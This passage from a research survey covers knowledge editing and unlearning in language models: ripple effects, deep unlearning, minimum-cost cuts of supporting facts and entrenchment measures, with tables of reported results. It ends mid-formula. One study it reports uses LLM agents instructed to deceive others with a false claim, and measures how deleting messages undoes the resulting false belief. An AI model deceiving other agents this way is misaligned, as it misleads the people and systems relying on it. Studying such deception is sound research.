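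Llama-3.1-8B is small by the standards of late 2026, and in larger models an edit may change more of what follows from it. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME's accuracy rose with model size, across models from 345 million to 20 billion parameters. The best current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and reasoning before answering helped even GPT-J.

### Why some consequences change and others do not

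Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, propose that an edit spreads along similarities in how the model stores facts, whatever their logical relation. They measure this with gradients. The gradient of an answer is a list with one number for each weight, showing how much a small increase in that weight would raise the answer's probability. For two facts x and y, with questions q and answers a, their measure is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

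GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ|qₓ), ∇P(aᵧ|qᵧ))

Calculus gives a reason to expect this to matter. If a training step changes the weights by a small multiple η of the gradient of x, the probability of the answer to y changes by approximately

η × |∇P(aₓ|qₓ)| × |∇P(aᵧ|qᵧ)| × GradSim(x, y)

Suppose a model has only two weights. Let the gradient for 450°F as the cake temperature be (1, 0), the gradient for 450°F in the oven's code be (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for the misprint story be (0, 1). A step that lowers the probability of the first by 0.05 lowers the probability of the second by 0.03. It does not change the probability of the misprint story, no matter how closely the story is logically connected to the temperature. ROME and MEMIT do not take steps of this kind, so the formula is only a rough guide to their effects.

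Qin and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 and found a correlation of up to 0.85 between this similarity and the success of ripple effects on RippleEdits. They note that this correlation does not establish a cause. Their data points also form two clusters, probably successful and failed edits, and a difference between clusters can produce a high correlation even if the relation within each is weak. In addition, similarity did not predict how much the answer changed for facts that an edit should leave alone, although it should have if similar gradients were what spread an edit.

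Their examples of failure still fit the idea fairly well. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", as in the negation tests by Liu and colleagues. The statement and its negation had very similar gradients. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the models tended to repeat "Syria" instead of answering "Arabic", and the gradient for "Syria" was closer to the edit's gradient than the one for "Arabic" was. In a model trained on Chinese and English, edits in one language hardly changed answers in the other, and the gradient similarities between the two languages were close to zero. So if the cake temperature were corrected in English, a Chinese-speaking user could still get the old one.

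In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) argue that an edit's unwanted changes, which they also call ripple effects, mostly affect facts whose internal representations are similar to the edited fact's, even if a database shows no link between them. Their data only partly support this. After 50 ROME edits to scattered facts, the damage was nearly everywhere and similarity no longer predicted its location. Facts with no similarity link to an edited fact were damaged about as much as its closest neighbours.

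### Edits without definite consequences

All these tests assume that someone knows what should follow from an edit, but Hase and colleagues object that often nobody does. Suppose a model learns from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possibility most similar to the actual world, but it is often unclear which one that is. Other consequences are matters of degree. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, and even experts may disagree about how much. The right conclusion also depends on what else the model believes, so two models could respond differently to the same edit and both be rational.

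The benchmarks mostly avoid this problem by holding every other fact fixed. One MQuAKE item makes James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and moves the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. When asked where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters, the model is then expected to answer Beijing. But James Watt the engineer died in 1819, so a sensible reasoner might conclude that a different James Watt created the film.

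RippleEdits has a similar difficulty with Prince's mother. Its example of relation specificity keeps her the same after the edit, but one of the rules that Cohen and colleagues use to generate questions gives siblings the same mother. Under that rule, if Prince and Carminowe are siblings, at least one of them must have a different mother than before, and logic doesn't determine which.

Hase and colleagues responded with a test in which the right answer is known exactly. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about an invented world, using names and relations from Wikidata, and trained a small language model on them from scratch. Some properties in this world make others more likely; for example, where people studied affects their probable occupation. The researchers fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences to calculate what an ideal reasoner should believe before and after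 an edit.

The Bayesian model works by counting. If nₒ is the number of sentences that give object o for a subject s and relation r, then

p(o | s, r) = (1 + nₒ) / Σⱼ(1 + nⱼ)

where the sum runs over all possible objects. Suppose that there are four universities, and six sentences place someone at the first and none at the others. The probability of the first is 7/10. An edit in favour of the second university can count as 1,000 further sentences, which raises its probability to 1,001/1,010, or about 99 per cent. The probability of an occupation d is then an average over the universities u:

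p(d | s) = Σᵤ p(d | u) × p(u | s)

Suppose half the graduates of the second university go into politics, as does a tenth of everyone else. The probability that this person is a politician is then about 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.1, or 50 per cent.

Hase and colleagues edited the language model by finetuning it with a rank-one change to some of its weight matrices. It learned the edited sentences perfectly. When an edit should also have changed a related fact, the model's accuracy on that fact fell from 97 per cent to 1 per cent. The average error in its probabilities for those facts rose from 0.34 to 0.59. In one example, it accepted the edited claim about a woman's university but not a sentence stating that the claim was true.

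These results are exact, but they come from a model with only 83 million parameters, which never learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean. It may have memorised each person's occupation rather than inferring it from their education. If so, the edit had no inference to trigger, and the failure is due to the model as much as to the editing method. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better.

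The invented world solves the problem of undetermined consequences by stipulation. EchoEdit's evaluation does not address the problem, since it uses the answers already fixed in MQuAKE and RippleEdits. MQuAKE's set of true updates comes closer to solving it, because the real world determines what else is true after a change of prime minister. The real world also determines the answers when someone corrects a false belief system. For example, whether the 350°F figure is a misprint has a definite answer, and an editor can test for it even if the model could not have inferred it from the temperature alone. The problem remains serious for unlearning, which removes a belief and leaves several possibilities open.

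### Erasing the old fact while writing the new one

Under the Levi identity, a reasoner should give up whatever implies ¬q before adding the belief q. Two editing methods approximate this by weakening the model's old answer as well as strengthening the new one.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, suspected that traces of the old fact pull a model back to its old answers. To measure those traces, they took the raw score D that the model gives the old answer o, before it turns scores into probabilities, and compared it with the scores of all other tokens:

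Retain score = (Dₒ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of all the scores and σ is their standard deviation. After ROME edits, GPT-J gave more old answers to multi-hop questions, and fewer correct ones, when the retain score was higher. The paper's method, KELE, adds a penalty to ROME's search for a new value whenever the old answer ranks too high among the model's candidates.

Across three prompt styles, GPT-J's average accuracy on MQuAKE was 24.0 per cent with KELE, compared with 14.6 per cent with ROME. KELE also reduced the share of old answers from 18.4 to 13.0 per cent. When the model wrote out its reasoning, accuracy was 43.2 per cent with KELE and 27.5 per cent with ROME. However, locality on CounterFact fell by 2.5 points, and accuracy on GPT-2 XL improved by less than 2 points.

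The experiment is better evidence than the correlation, because erasing more of the old fact changed the answers. But leftover knowledge explains only part of the problem. Under ROME, roughly a fifth of GPT-J's wrong answers were the old ones. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of LLaMA's failures on RippleEdits and found that 20.5 per cent were old answers, 45 per cent were evasions such as "a mystery", and the rest were wrong or irrelevant. Most failed edits disrupt the model's old beliefs about the consequences without replacing them with the right ones.

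Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *CoME*, add erasure to MEMIT and PMET. They calculate one vector that would write the new fact, δ, and another that would write the old fact, δ′. Since both vectors also carry general language ability, they estimate the shared part, δ″, and leave it alone. The value z that the editor was going to write becomes

z′ = z − α(δ′ − δ″)

with α set to 0.1, and only in the fifth of its components that the subtraction would change most. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, generality rose from 88.6 to 91.1 per cent and locality fell from 73.7 to 73.2. On Llama-3 the gain in generality was under one point. Jung and colleagues did not use multi-hop questions, so these results say little about consequences.

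KELE and CoME both erase and write in a single calculation instead of one after the other, but this matters less than how little they erase. A contraction of the baking system has to break every kernel of *p*, including the ones that involve the bakeries and the misprint. Both methods lower the score of one old answer to one question, which at best breaks the kernel that contains *p* alone.

### Questions that lead back to the old belief

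RippleEdits and MQuAKE test whether an edited model's answers reflect the consequences of the new fact. They rarely test whether the model's other beliefs lead back to the old one, although some of their questions come close. Suppose that a model has accepted Sunak as prime minister but still believes that Carrie Johnson is married to the prime minister. If it also knows whom she married, it can infer that Boris Johnson is prime minister. MQuAKE counts the answer about the marriage as a missed consequence of the edit, but it never tests whether the model uses that belief to recover the old one.

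Both benchmarks would miss many of the beliefs that support a false one, because they generate their questions from chains of relations in a database, such as a person's employer and the employer's headquarters. The belief that professional bakeries bake at 450°F is a reason to believe the wrong cake temperature, but no such chain connects the corrected temperature to it. A model could answer every question about ovens, kitchens and maintenance correctly and still believe that professional bakeries bake at 450°F.

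This omission is more serious when a model reasons in writing. Working step by step, the model can carry a corrected belief into new conclusions, which is why its scores improve, but it can equally well start from its beliefs about the bakeries and the misprint. A test of these supporting beliefs would ask the corrected model to work out the cake temperature from what it believes about bakeries and cookbooks, and check whether it answers 450°F.

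## Removing the beliefs from which a removed fact can be inferred

*ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) tests whether an edited model's other beliefs lead back to the old one. It has a model reason in writing about a fact, turns the model's statements into a network of connected facts, and has people correct the mistakes. It then draws chains of up to five questions from this network, each building on the last answer. For the fact that Harry Potter went to school at Hogwarts, one chain establishes that his house is Gryffindor and then that Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts.

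After AlphaEdit changed Harry's school to Ilvermorny, about 80 per cent of the chains still led to Hogwarts. The table gives results for 21 edited facts on scales from 0 to 1.

| Model and method | Edit succeeded | Old fact recovered through chains | Related knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, AlphaEdit | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3, MEMIT | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3, ROME | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
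| Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5, MEMIT | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5, ROME | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

ROME seems to prevent recovery best, but it also destroyed about a third of the related knowledge, so many chains of inference probably broke because the model had lost facts at random. None of these methods looks for the beliefs that support the removed fact. Because the tester chooses the questions, the results show that someone could lead the model to recover the answer "Hogwarts", but not how often it would do so by itself.

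### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, explicitly aimed to remove not only a target fact but also the facts that support it. In their main example, a model should forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If it still knows that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, the forgotten fact can be inferred. They call unlearning superficial when it removes only the target, and deep when the target no longer follows from the facts that remain.

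The definition needs a set of known facts K and a set of rules R. One rule is that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. (Stepchildren would break this rule, but the invented families have none.) The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains K and everything that the rules let one derive from it. If a method removes the facts U, it has deeply unlearned the target k when

k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R)

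A minimal removal set U\* achieves this, and putting back any of its members would make k derivable again. In the example, if there are no other supports, one minimal set contains the target and the fact about Camila's husband, and another contains the target and the fact about Wyatt's father. Kernel contraction would produce these sets, since each takes at least one member from every kernel. However, the rules themselves cannot be removed. In the baking system, a→p and b→p would count as rules, so the only option is to remove *p*, *a* and *b*.

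Wu and colleagues score a method by two numbers. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share:

Recall = max |U ∩ U\*| / |U\*|

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that minimal set that the model still knows. In the example, a method that removes only the target has a recall of 1/2. A method that removes the target and both supports has a recall of 1 but loses a little accuracy, because it needed to remove only one of the supports.

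They invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, wrote 48 rules about families, and finetuned four models on the facts. They then tried to remove 55 of the family relationships, one at a time, with four methods. These included gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the target as a bad answer and makes it less likely than it was in the original model. Gradient ascent removed targets superficially with little damage to other facts. But no method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The best average accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama-2, so the model lost roughly 160 of its 700 facts when a single relationship was removed. Most of the damage was to other family relationships.

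Even a recall of 0.8 is a generous standard, because a removal that blocks every derivation must include at least one complete minimal set. If recall is below 1, the target still follows. The measured values are estimates, since finding the best minimal set is NP-hard in general. Random sampling found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts. Larger models did somewhat better, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because they capture the relations between facts better, though the largest had only 8 billion parameters.

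### Supports that make a fact likely

Unlike facts about families, most beliefs have supports that make them likely without proving them, and a model holds some of those supports only weakly. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this looser kind of inference. They took 200 real facts that each of two models knew from its original training, applied five unlearning methods in several versions, and searched each unlearned model for chains of up to three facts linking the target fact's subject to its object. They included a fact only if the model answered "yes" to it with enough confidence. A stronger language model, o4-mini, served as the adversary and rated from 0 to 5 how confidently it could infer the target from these facts alone. They measured the effectiveness of unlearning by the average relative fall in this rating.

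In most settings, effectiveness was at least 20 per cent lower when the adversary could use supports than when it had only the model's answer about the target, and in more than half of the settings it was over 30 per cent lower. One forgotten fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The adversary recovered it from two other facts: B+H is known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that company owns Brookfield Place. The inference is only a reasonable guess, the kind a strict contraction would ignore.

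Unlearning looked more effective when Wei and colleagues included only facts that the model held with high confidence, so the adversary had also been using beliefs the model held less confidently to infer the removed facts. The adversary's ratings agreed well with those of three doctoral students on 50 targets, although the students sometimes missed inferences in networks of 50 to 100 facts.

Heavy damage to a model's other beliefs did not always prevent it from recovering the removed fact. On Llama-3, one version of the SCRUB method scored 0.959 on the target alone and 0.658 with supports included, even though fewer than a quarter of the original supports survived and 85 per cent of the answers to neighbouring questions had changed. A version of NPO did much better on the same model, scoring 0.585 with supports included and leaving 94 per cent of neighbouring answers unchanged, but it achieved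 almost nothing on Qwen2.5. With results this uneven, an editor has little basis for choosing a method in advance.

The *GONE* benchmark (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tests the unlearned model itself with direct, paraphrased and reversed questions about each forgotten fact, and with questions that take two or three steps to answer. Scores run from 0, if the model still gives the forgotten answer, to 1, if none of it appears. With NPO, Llama-3 scored 0.635 on direct questions, 0.406 on multi-step ones and 0.209 on reversed ones. With AlphaEdit, used here for unlearning, it scored 0.487, 0.348 and 0.289 on the same three types.

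Dahal and colleagues' method, NEDS, combines NPO with ordinary training on about ten related facts, so that the model keeps these facts while losing the target. It scored 1.000 on direct and multi-step questions and 0.725 on reversed ones, and the model answered unrelated questions about as well as before. The suppression is impressive, but it is not a contraction, because NEDS deliberately protects the target's neighbours. Some of these may support the target, and an outsider could still infer it from them. The score also rises whenever the model stops giving the answer, whatever it writes instead.

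Dahal and colleagues found that commonsense associations, such as what an object is used for, were harder to remove than encyclopedic facts. The belief that professionals know the right way to bake is closer to a commonsense association.

### Finding the cheapest cut

The beliefs that support a fact also have other uses, so removing all of them can do unnecessary damage. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) look for the set whose removal breaks every chain of inference with the least damage. They use facts from the Harry Potter novels. Suppose the model should forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. The method has four steps.

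The first is a search for possible chains. The researchers ask the model for facts about Ron and collect the names in its answer. They add unmentioned names that a tool called the Jacobian lens can decode from the activity in the model's middle layers. They ask the model whether and how each named character is related to Ron, then repeat the process from each new character until the chain reaches Ginny or a maximum length.

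Many of these chains don't support the target. Ron and Ginny both attend Hogwarts, for example, but so do hundreds of others. In the second step, another language model judges whether the facts in each chain, taken alone, support the target. The researchers also use multiple-choice questions to check that the original model holds each fact.

Third, each surviving fact t receives a cost c(t) equal to the model's confidence in it, after a correction that brings confidence closer to actual accuracy. Fourth, an algorithm finds the set of facts C that breaks every chain at the lowest total cost:

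C\* = argmin Σ c(t), summed over the facts t in C

The researchers then unlearn the facts in C\* together with the target. With confidences invented for illustration, the Weasley network might look like this:

| Fact | Chain | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father. | Arthur | 0.90 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father. | Arthur | 0.80 |
| Molly is Ron's mother. | Molly | 0.95 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother. | Molly | 0.70 |

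Breaking both chains requires removing one fact from each. Removing the two facts about Ginny's parents has the lowest total penalty, 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50, and leaves the facts about Ron's parents in the model. Removing both facts about Ron's parents instead would have a penalty of 1.85.

### How the cut differs from kernel contraction

Each chain that supports the target corresponds to a kernel, and the cut removes at least one link from every chain, just as a contraction removes at least one belief from every kernel. Restricting the supports to chains makes the calculation practical. Finding a minimum-weight set of beliefs to remove is NP-hard for arbitrary kernels, whereas fast exact algorithms exist for cutting the paths between two points in a network. However, the restriction requires every support to be a link on a path from the target's subject to its object, which excludes the misprint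 story.

Contraction also assumes that someone has listed all the kernels. Wang and colleagues had to search for theirs, and any they missed stayed in the model. On Gemma4-31B their search found 1,376 verified chains, while a search of a reference network built from the novels found 2,794. On Qwen3.5-27B the figures were 2,618 and 3,197. The search of the model found at least one chain for 93 per cent of targets on Gemma and 96 per cent on Qwen. Without the Jacobian lens, the figure for Gemma fell to 76 per cent.

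Another difference is in the cost of removing a belief, for which Wang and colleagues use confidence as a proxy. They describe it as a proxy, and it is at best a rough guide to entrenchment. Someone can be equally sure that they had toast this morning and that dropped objects fall, but would give up the first belief far more readily.

Minimizing the total confidence of the removed beliefs could go badly wrong for a false belief system. Suppose the model believes, with a confidence of 0.5 each, that professional bakeries bake at 450°F and that cookery schools teach this. Both claims are false, and each supports *p* only together with the true belief that professionals know their trade, which the model holds with a confidence of 0.6. Removing both false claims gives up a total of 1.0, while removing the shared true belief gives up only 0.6, so this method would remove the true belief and keep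 the false claims. If the same numbers measured entrenchment, giving up the least entrenched member of each kernel would remove the two false claims instead.

An editor who knows which supporting beliefs are false could count removing them as no loss. Wang and colleagues had no reason to try this, because all the facts in their network are true within the novels and removing any of them is a loss.

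### What the cut achieved

Wang and colleagues targeted the 100 facts with the most supporting chains and compared three training sets: the targets alone, the targets with every support found, and the targets with the cut. The table shows the results for NPO with a retain loss, which also trains the model normally on facts it should keep.

| Model and facts unlearned | Number of facts | Unlearning score | Local knowledge kept | Reasoning test |
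|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B, targets alone | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| Gemma4-31B, all supports | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |
| Gemma4-31B, cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets alone | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, all supports | 616 | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.882 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, cut | 236 | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.886 |

The unlearning score is based on the chains in the reference network. A chain scores 1 if the model now gets any of its facts wrong. Otherwise, its score is the relative drop in the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact. Local knowledge is the share of answers that stay the same for facts that are within three steps of a target but don't help support it.

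On Qwen, the cut seems worthwhile because it gives most of the benefit of removing all supports and does much less damage. On Gemma, it achieved less than a third of the possible improvement. Contraction removes beliefs by definition, but here training still has to remove the selected facts, and the chains of inference that the search missed remain.

The near-perfect 0.999 on Gemma is limited evidence of success, because a model that has forgotten everything about the Weasleys gets every chain wrong and so scores 1. Plain gradient ascent on all supports did this to Gemma, which then scored 1.000 for unlearning and zero for both local knowledge and reasoning.

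Unlearning the targets alone also broke a surprisingly large number of chains. The targets come from one densely connected story, so some of them probably support others, and some of the effect is probably collateral damage. Enlarging Qwen's target-only training set to 236 examples raised the score from 0.555 to 0.716, so about half of the cut's advantage came from training on more examples and the other half from choosing supports.

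The method became less effective as the number of targets grew. Averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen, the score under the cut was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The later targets had fewer known chains, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the search missed a larger share of their chains. A system of a few dozen false beliefs would be at the easy end of this range if someone could map it as thoroughly as the family relations in seven novels.

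Unlearning a fact can strengthen the beliefs that support it. One test used LoRA, a form of training that takes less compute and adjusts small added matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged. When the five methods removed only the targets, three had negative scores on Qwen, meaning that the model had become more confident in the remaining chains. Under the cut, four of the five scored above zero, ranging from 0.141 to 0.789, and the best of them lowered the reasoning score from 0.900 to 0.622.

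### Do models keep track of their supports?

This approach assumes that the model's belief in the target depends on the beliefs that support it. If models are more like Harman's forgetful believer, removing the supports keeps an outsider from inferring the target but may not change what the model believes. Nobody can yet observe directly which stored beliefs depend on which others, but experiments with reasons given in a prompt offer indirect evidence.

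In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) had ten models choose among three candidates by picking whoever had priority or, if no one did, whoever had the highest score. After a model chose the candidate with priority, a message withdrew the priority and repeated the question. In half the cases that candidate also had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same.

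All ten models answered the first question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1 per cent of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7 per cent of the time when it should have stayed the same. Doyle's truth maintenance system would have checked for another justification and kept B. The models often treated the loss of one reason for a conclusion as a reason against it, and some of their written explanations excluded B from the comparison.

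The 93.1 per cent is weaker evidence of tracking than it appears, because a model that always switched to the next-best candidate would get all of those cases right. Qwen3-14B came close to doing this, with 100 per cent accuracy in the cases that called for a change and 17.1 per cent in the others. In ordinary conversation, someone who withdraws a remark and repeats the question usually expects a new answer, and the models may have learned to respond accordingly. When the models wrote a brief reason first, accuracy rose to 74.5 per cent for answers that should have stayed and was 91.8 per cent for those that should have changed, so they can weigh the remaining evidence to some extent.

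Two sets of harder logic problems produced the same imbalance, though the models often got the first question wrong on those problems. A set about tracking events over time did not produce it. Telling models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 percentage points on questions whose answers should have stayed the same. Finetuning on examples raised it by more than 30 points on each kind of problem, but training on the candidate task raised it by only 2 to 6 points on the others. Park and colleagues leave open whether the models learned to reassess evidence or just the pattern of each task.

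If stored beliefs behaved the same way, correcting them would be easier than AGM theory implies, because removing one support would often remove the target belief too, even with other supports intact. But the models in this experiment received a message announcing the withdrawal, and an edit to the weights doesn't come with one.

Another experiment removed reasons for a belief without telling the model. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, studied groups of language models that schedule meetings by posting messages to one another. Some models had instructions to deceive, and falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. In 220 cases where another model had accepted the claim, Chidichimo deleted some of the messages and asked that model again.

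To choose the messages, Chidichimo measured how strongly a set of messages S favours the false answer, written h(S). If M is the full set, the necessity of message i is the support lost by deleting it, and its sufficiency is the support it provides alone:

necessity = h(M) − h(M∖{i})

sufficiency = h({i}) − h(∅)

When two messages make the same claim, either may be sufficient without the other. In belief contraction terms, each is then a kernel by itself. Of the 220 cases, 188 had this redundancy.

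| Messages deleted | False answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The single most necessary message | 50% |
| A random set, as large as the selected one | 41% |
| The selected set (on average 8.2 of 16.8 messages) | 2% |

Deleting the selected set raised correct answers from 18 to 80 per cent. This is the clearest demonstration that a false belief can survive losing its most important support but collapse when all the redundant supports are removed. Deleting a message removes it completely, which no change to the weights achieves, so the 2 per cent is a best case. The messages also mostly repeated one claim, whereas the supports in a false belief system give different reasons for a belief.

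### From true facts to false ones

The unlearning studies remove facts that are true, either in the real world or within a story. Ron and Ginny's relationship follows from many other facts because Rowling described their family consistently, and the real world is consistent too. A true fact therefore tends to be inferable from many others, and an editor who removes those also removes true knowledge. A false belief may have far fewer beliefs supporting it, and the model's true beliefs may count against it. A model that has lost *p*, for example, retains thousands of recipes that call for 350°F. For both reasons, a false system should be easier to undo than a true one of the same size.

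The advantage shrinks if the system includes beliefs like the misprint story, which explain away that contrary evidence. Such beliefs are also harder to find. Most of the researchers could use a database or a set of novels to see which facts are related, but no comparable record lists the reasons a model might have for a mistake.

The invented families of Wu and colleagues come closest to an implanted false account, because the models learned them all at once through finetuning and had no earlier knowledge to contradict them. How a model learned something can affect how it forgets it. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) put copies of a small Llama model through the same kinds of training in six different orders, then made each copy unlearn one wording of an unsafe answer. A second wording with the same meaning also became unlikely in two of the copies,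 but not in the other four. The experiment tested wordings rather than beliefs from which a removed fact can be inferred, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying one result to every false belief. A falsehood that a model absorbed from the web over months of pretraining may respond differently to removal than one that researchers added recently.

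## Which beliefs resist change and which are damaged by it

Removing a belief seems to damage a model more if the model learned it in pretraining than in later finetuning. *PULSE* (2025) tests unlearning in multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Unlearning lowered accuracy on both pretrained and finetuned target facts. But removing pretrained facts reduced the models' general ability by over 90 per cent, while removing finetuned facts reduced it by at most about 10 per cent.

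In AGM theory, an entrenchment order determines which beliefs a reasoner gives up first. If something measurable in a language model behaved like this order, someone editing the model could predict which false beliefs would be hard to remove and which true ones the edit might damage. Researchers have tried several measures, but nearly all their experiments try to replace true beliefs with false ones, so they are only indirect evidence about correcting a false system.

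### How improbable the new answer is

Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, call new knowledge perplexing to the degree that the model finds it improbable before the edit:

perplexingness = −log P(new answer), before the edit

They measure how badly an edit failed by applying the same formula after the edit. The table shows the correlation between the two measures for 2,000 CounterFact edits per model.

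| Model | Finetuning | LoRA | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| GPT-J | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

All twelve correlations are positive and statistically significant, but some are tiny. With ROME on GPT-J, the starting probability accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation in the outcome.

Even a high correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the model resists the edit. Suppose an edit multiplies the odds of any new answer by 1,000. An answer that starts at odds of 1 to 100 ends at 10 to 1, while one that starts at 1 to 100,000 ends at 1 to 100. The second answer remains unlikely because it started with lower odds, even though the edit had the same effect on both. Entrenchment is also a property of the old belief, and Ge and colleagues found no significant correlation between an edit's success and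 the probability of the old answer.

They also tested whether general beliefs are harder to change than specific ones, as Gärdenfors's preference for keeping laws over single observations suggests. They built 99 chains such as British Shorthair, cat, animal, and edited both links, making the British Shorthair a kind of dog and the cat a kind of plant. All three models assigned lower probability to the more abstract changes. But these changes were significantly harder to make in only three of the twelve combinations of model and method: MEMIT on both GPT-2 models and ROME on GPT-2 XL.

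This measure is fairly encouraging for correcting a false belief. The true answer is often already in the training text, as 350°F is, so its probability should not be very low before the edit.

Improbable additions can also do more damage to a model's other beliefs. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), a model learned from a single text that joy is associated with the colour vermilion. It then gave vermilion as the colour of human skin, polluted water and sand, though it had previously given other answers with high certainty. The less probable the new word was before training, the more it spread to other answers, with a threshold at a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

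### Confidence in the old answer

*Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls knowledge stubborn if in-context editing, which only states the new fact in the prompt, fails to change the model's answer. This can happen because the model is too confident in the old answer or not confident enough in the new one.

In one of their examples, the prompt contained the statement that the official language of France is English, followed by a question about the official language of Marcellin Champagnat's country. Without the statement, the model's raw score for "French" was 7.055 higher than its score for "English", which made "French" about 1,160 times as probable (e^7.055). With the statement, the lead shrank to 0.516, which made "French" about 1.7 times as probable, so the model still answered "French".

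Their remedy, DeCK, subtracts part of the model's original preference from its new one:

score = log P(answer, with the new fact) − γ log P(answer, without it)

With γ = 0.2, "English" gains 0.2 × 7.055 = 1.411 on "French" and overtakes it. DeCK also gives extra weight to words from the new fact. It raised the accuracy of in-context editing on MQuAKE from 31.6 to 54.7 per cent for Llama-3-8B, so many of the edits had evidently been failing because of the old answers. But DeCK works only while the new fact is in the prompt.

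Bi and colleagues collected the MQuAKE items on which in-context editing had failed more than two thirds of the time. Because the items were chosen for these failures, in-context editing was bound to do badly on them. On Llama-2-13B it scored 29.4 per cent, compared with 63.8 on the full benchmark. ROME, which was not used to choose the items, did about as well on them as on the full benchmark, so whatever made these facts resist a prompt did not make them resist a change to the weights. ROME scored 40.2 per cent on these items and 39.4 on the full benchmark with the 13B model, and 19.3 and 18.2 with the 7B model.

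Some of the resistance to prompts comes from repetition in the training text. *LMEnt* (2025) reports in-context edits, such as making Rome the capital of France, at successive points in pretraining. The more often the subject and the true answer had appeared together, the less often these edits succeeded. At the first point tested, 58 to 78 per cent of edits worked. After roughly one pass through the text, the model's strongest associations had become resistant to these edits.

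*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) describes a similar effect in unlearning. In GPT-2 models trained from scratch on invented biographies, the biographies that appeared more often were harder to unlearn. Fame outside the training text cannot explain the difference, because the people were fictional. The same pattern appeared in OLMo-7B, which was trained on real text. Frequency is therefore the best candidate so far for a measure of something like entrenchment, because it predicts resistance to both prompts and unlearning. A false belief that a model learned from thousands of web pages should be harder to remove than one it learned from a handful.

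### How well known a fact is

Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, measured popularity in three ways: monthly visits to the subject's Wikipedia page, the number of links the subject has in Wikidata, and the number of two-step paths there between the subject and the object. They then made CounterFact edits with ROME and MEMIT.

Edits had a high success rate for both popular and obscure facts when tested on the prompts used to make them. Success dropped for the most popular facts when the prompts were rephrased, so testing only the original wording would miss this resistance. With ROME, success on rephrased prompts was below average by about 14 points for the most visited subjects, 21 for the most linked and 9 for those with the most paths to the object. With MEMIT, the gaps were 11, 13 and 7 points.

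The usual test sets for model editing contain few facts about popular subjects. Their subjects' Wikipedia pages typically get 100 to 1,000 visits a month, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for subjects in ordinary question-answering sets. Before editing, Llama-2-7B completed only 31.8 per cent of CounterFact prompts with the true answer, or 57.0 per cent when the prompt included worked examples. Many of these edits therefore replaced something the model hardly believed, and the same methods would probably succeed less often on an entrenched belief than they do on CounterFact, where their success rates are high.

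### Whether related answers agree

Coherentism suggests another measure of how firmly a model holds a belief, which is how well the belief fits with related ones. A belief that fits should be harder to dislodge than one the model has memorised in isolation. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed that repeating the same answer is a poor sign of a firm belief. They took 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, then added a prompt in which other AI agents unanimously gave the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 per cent.

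They then scored each fact by how well the model answers questions about its neighbours:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

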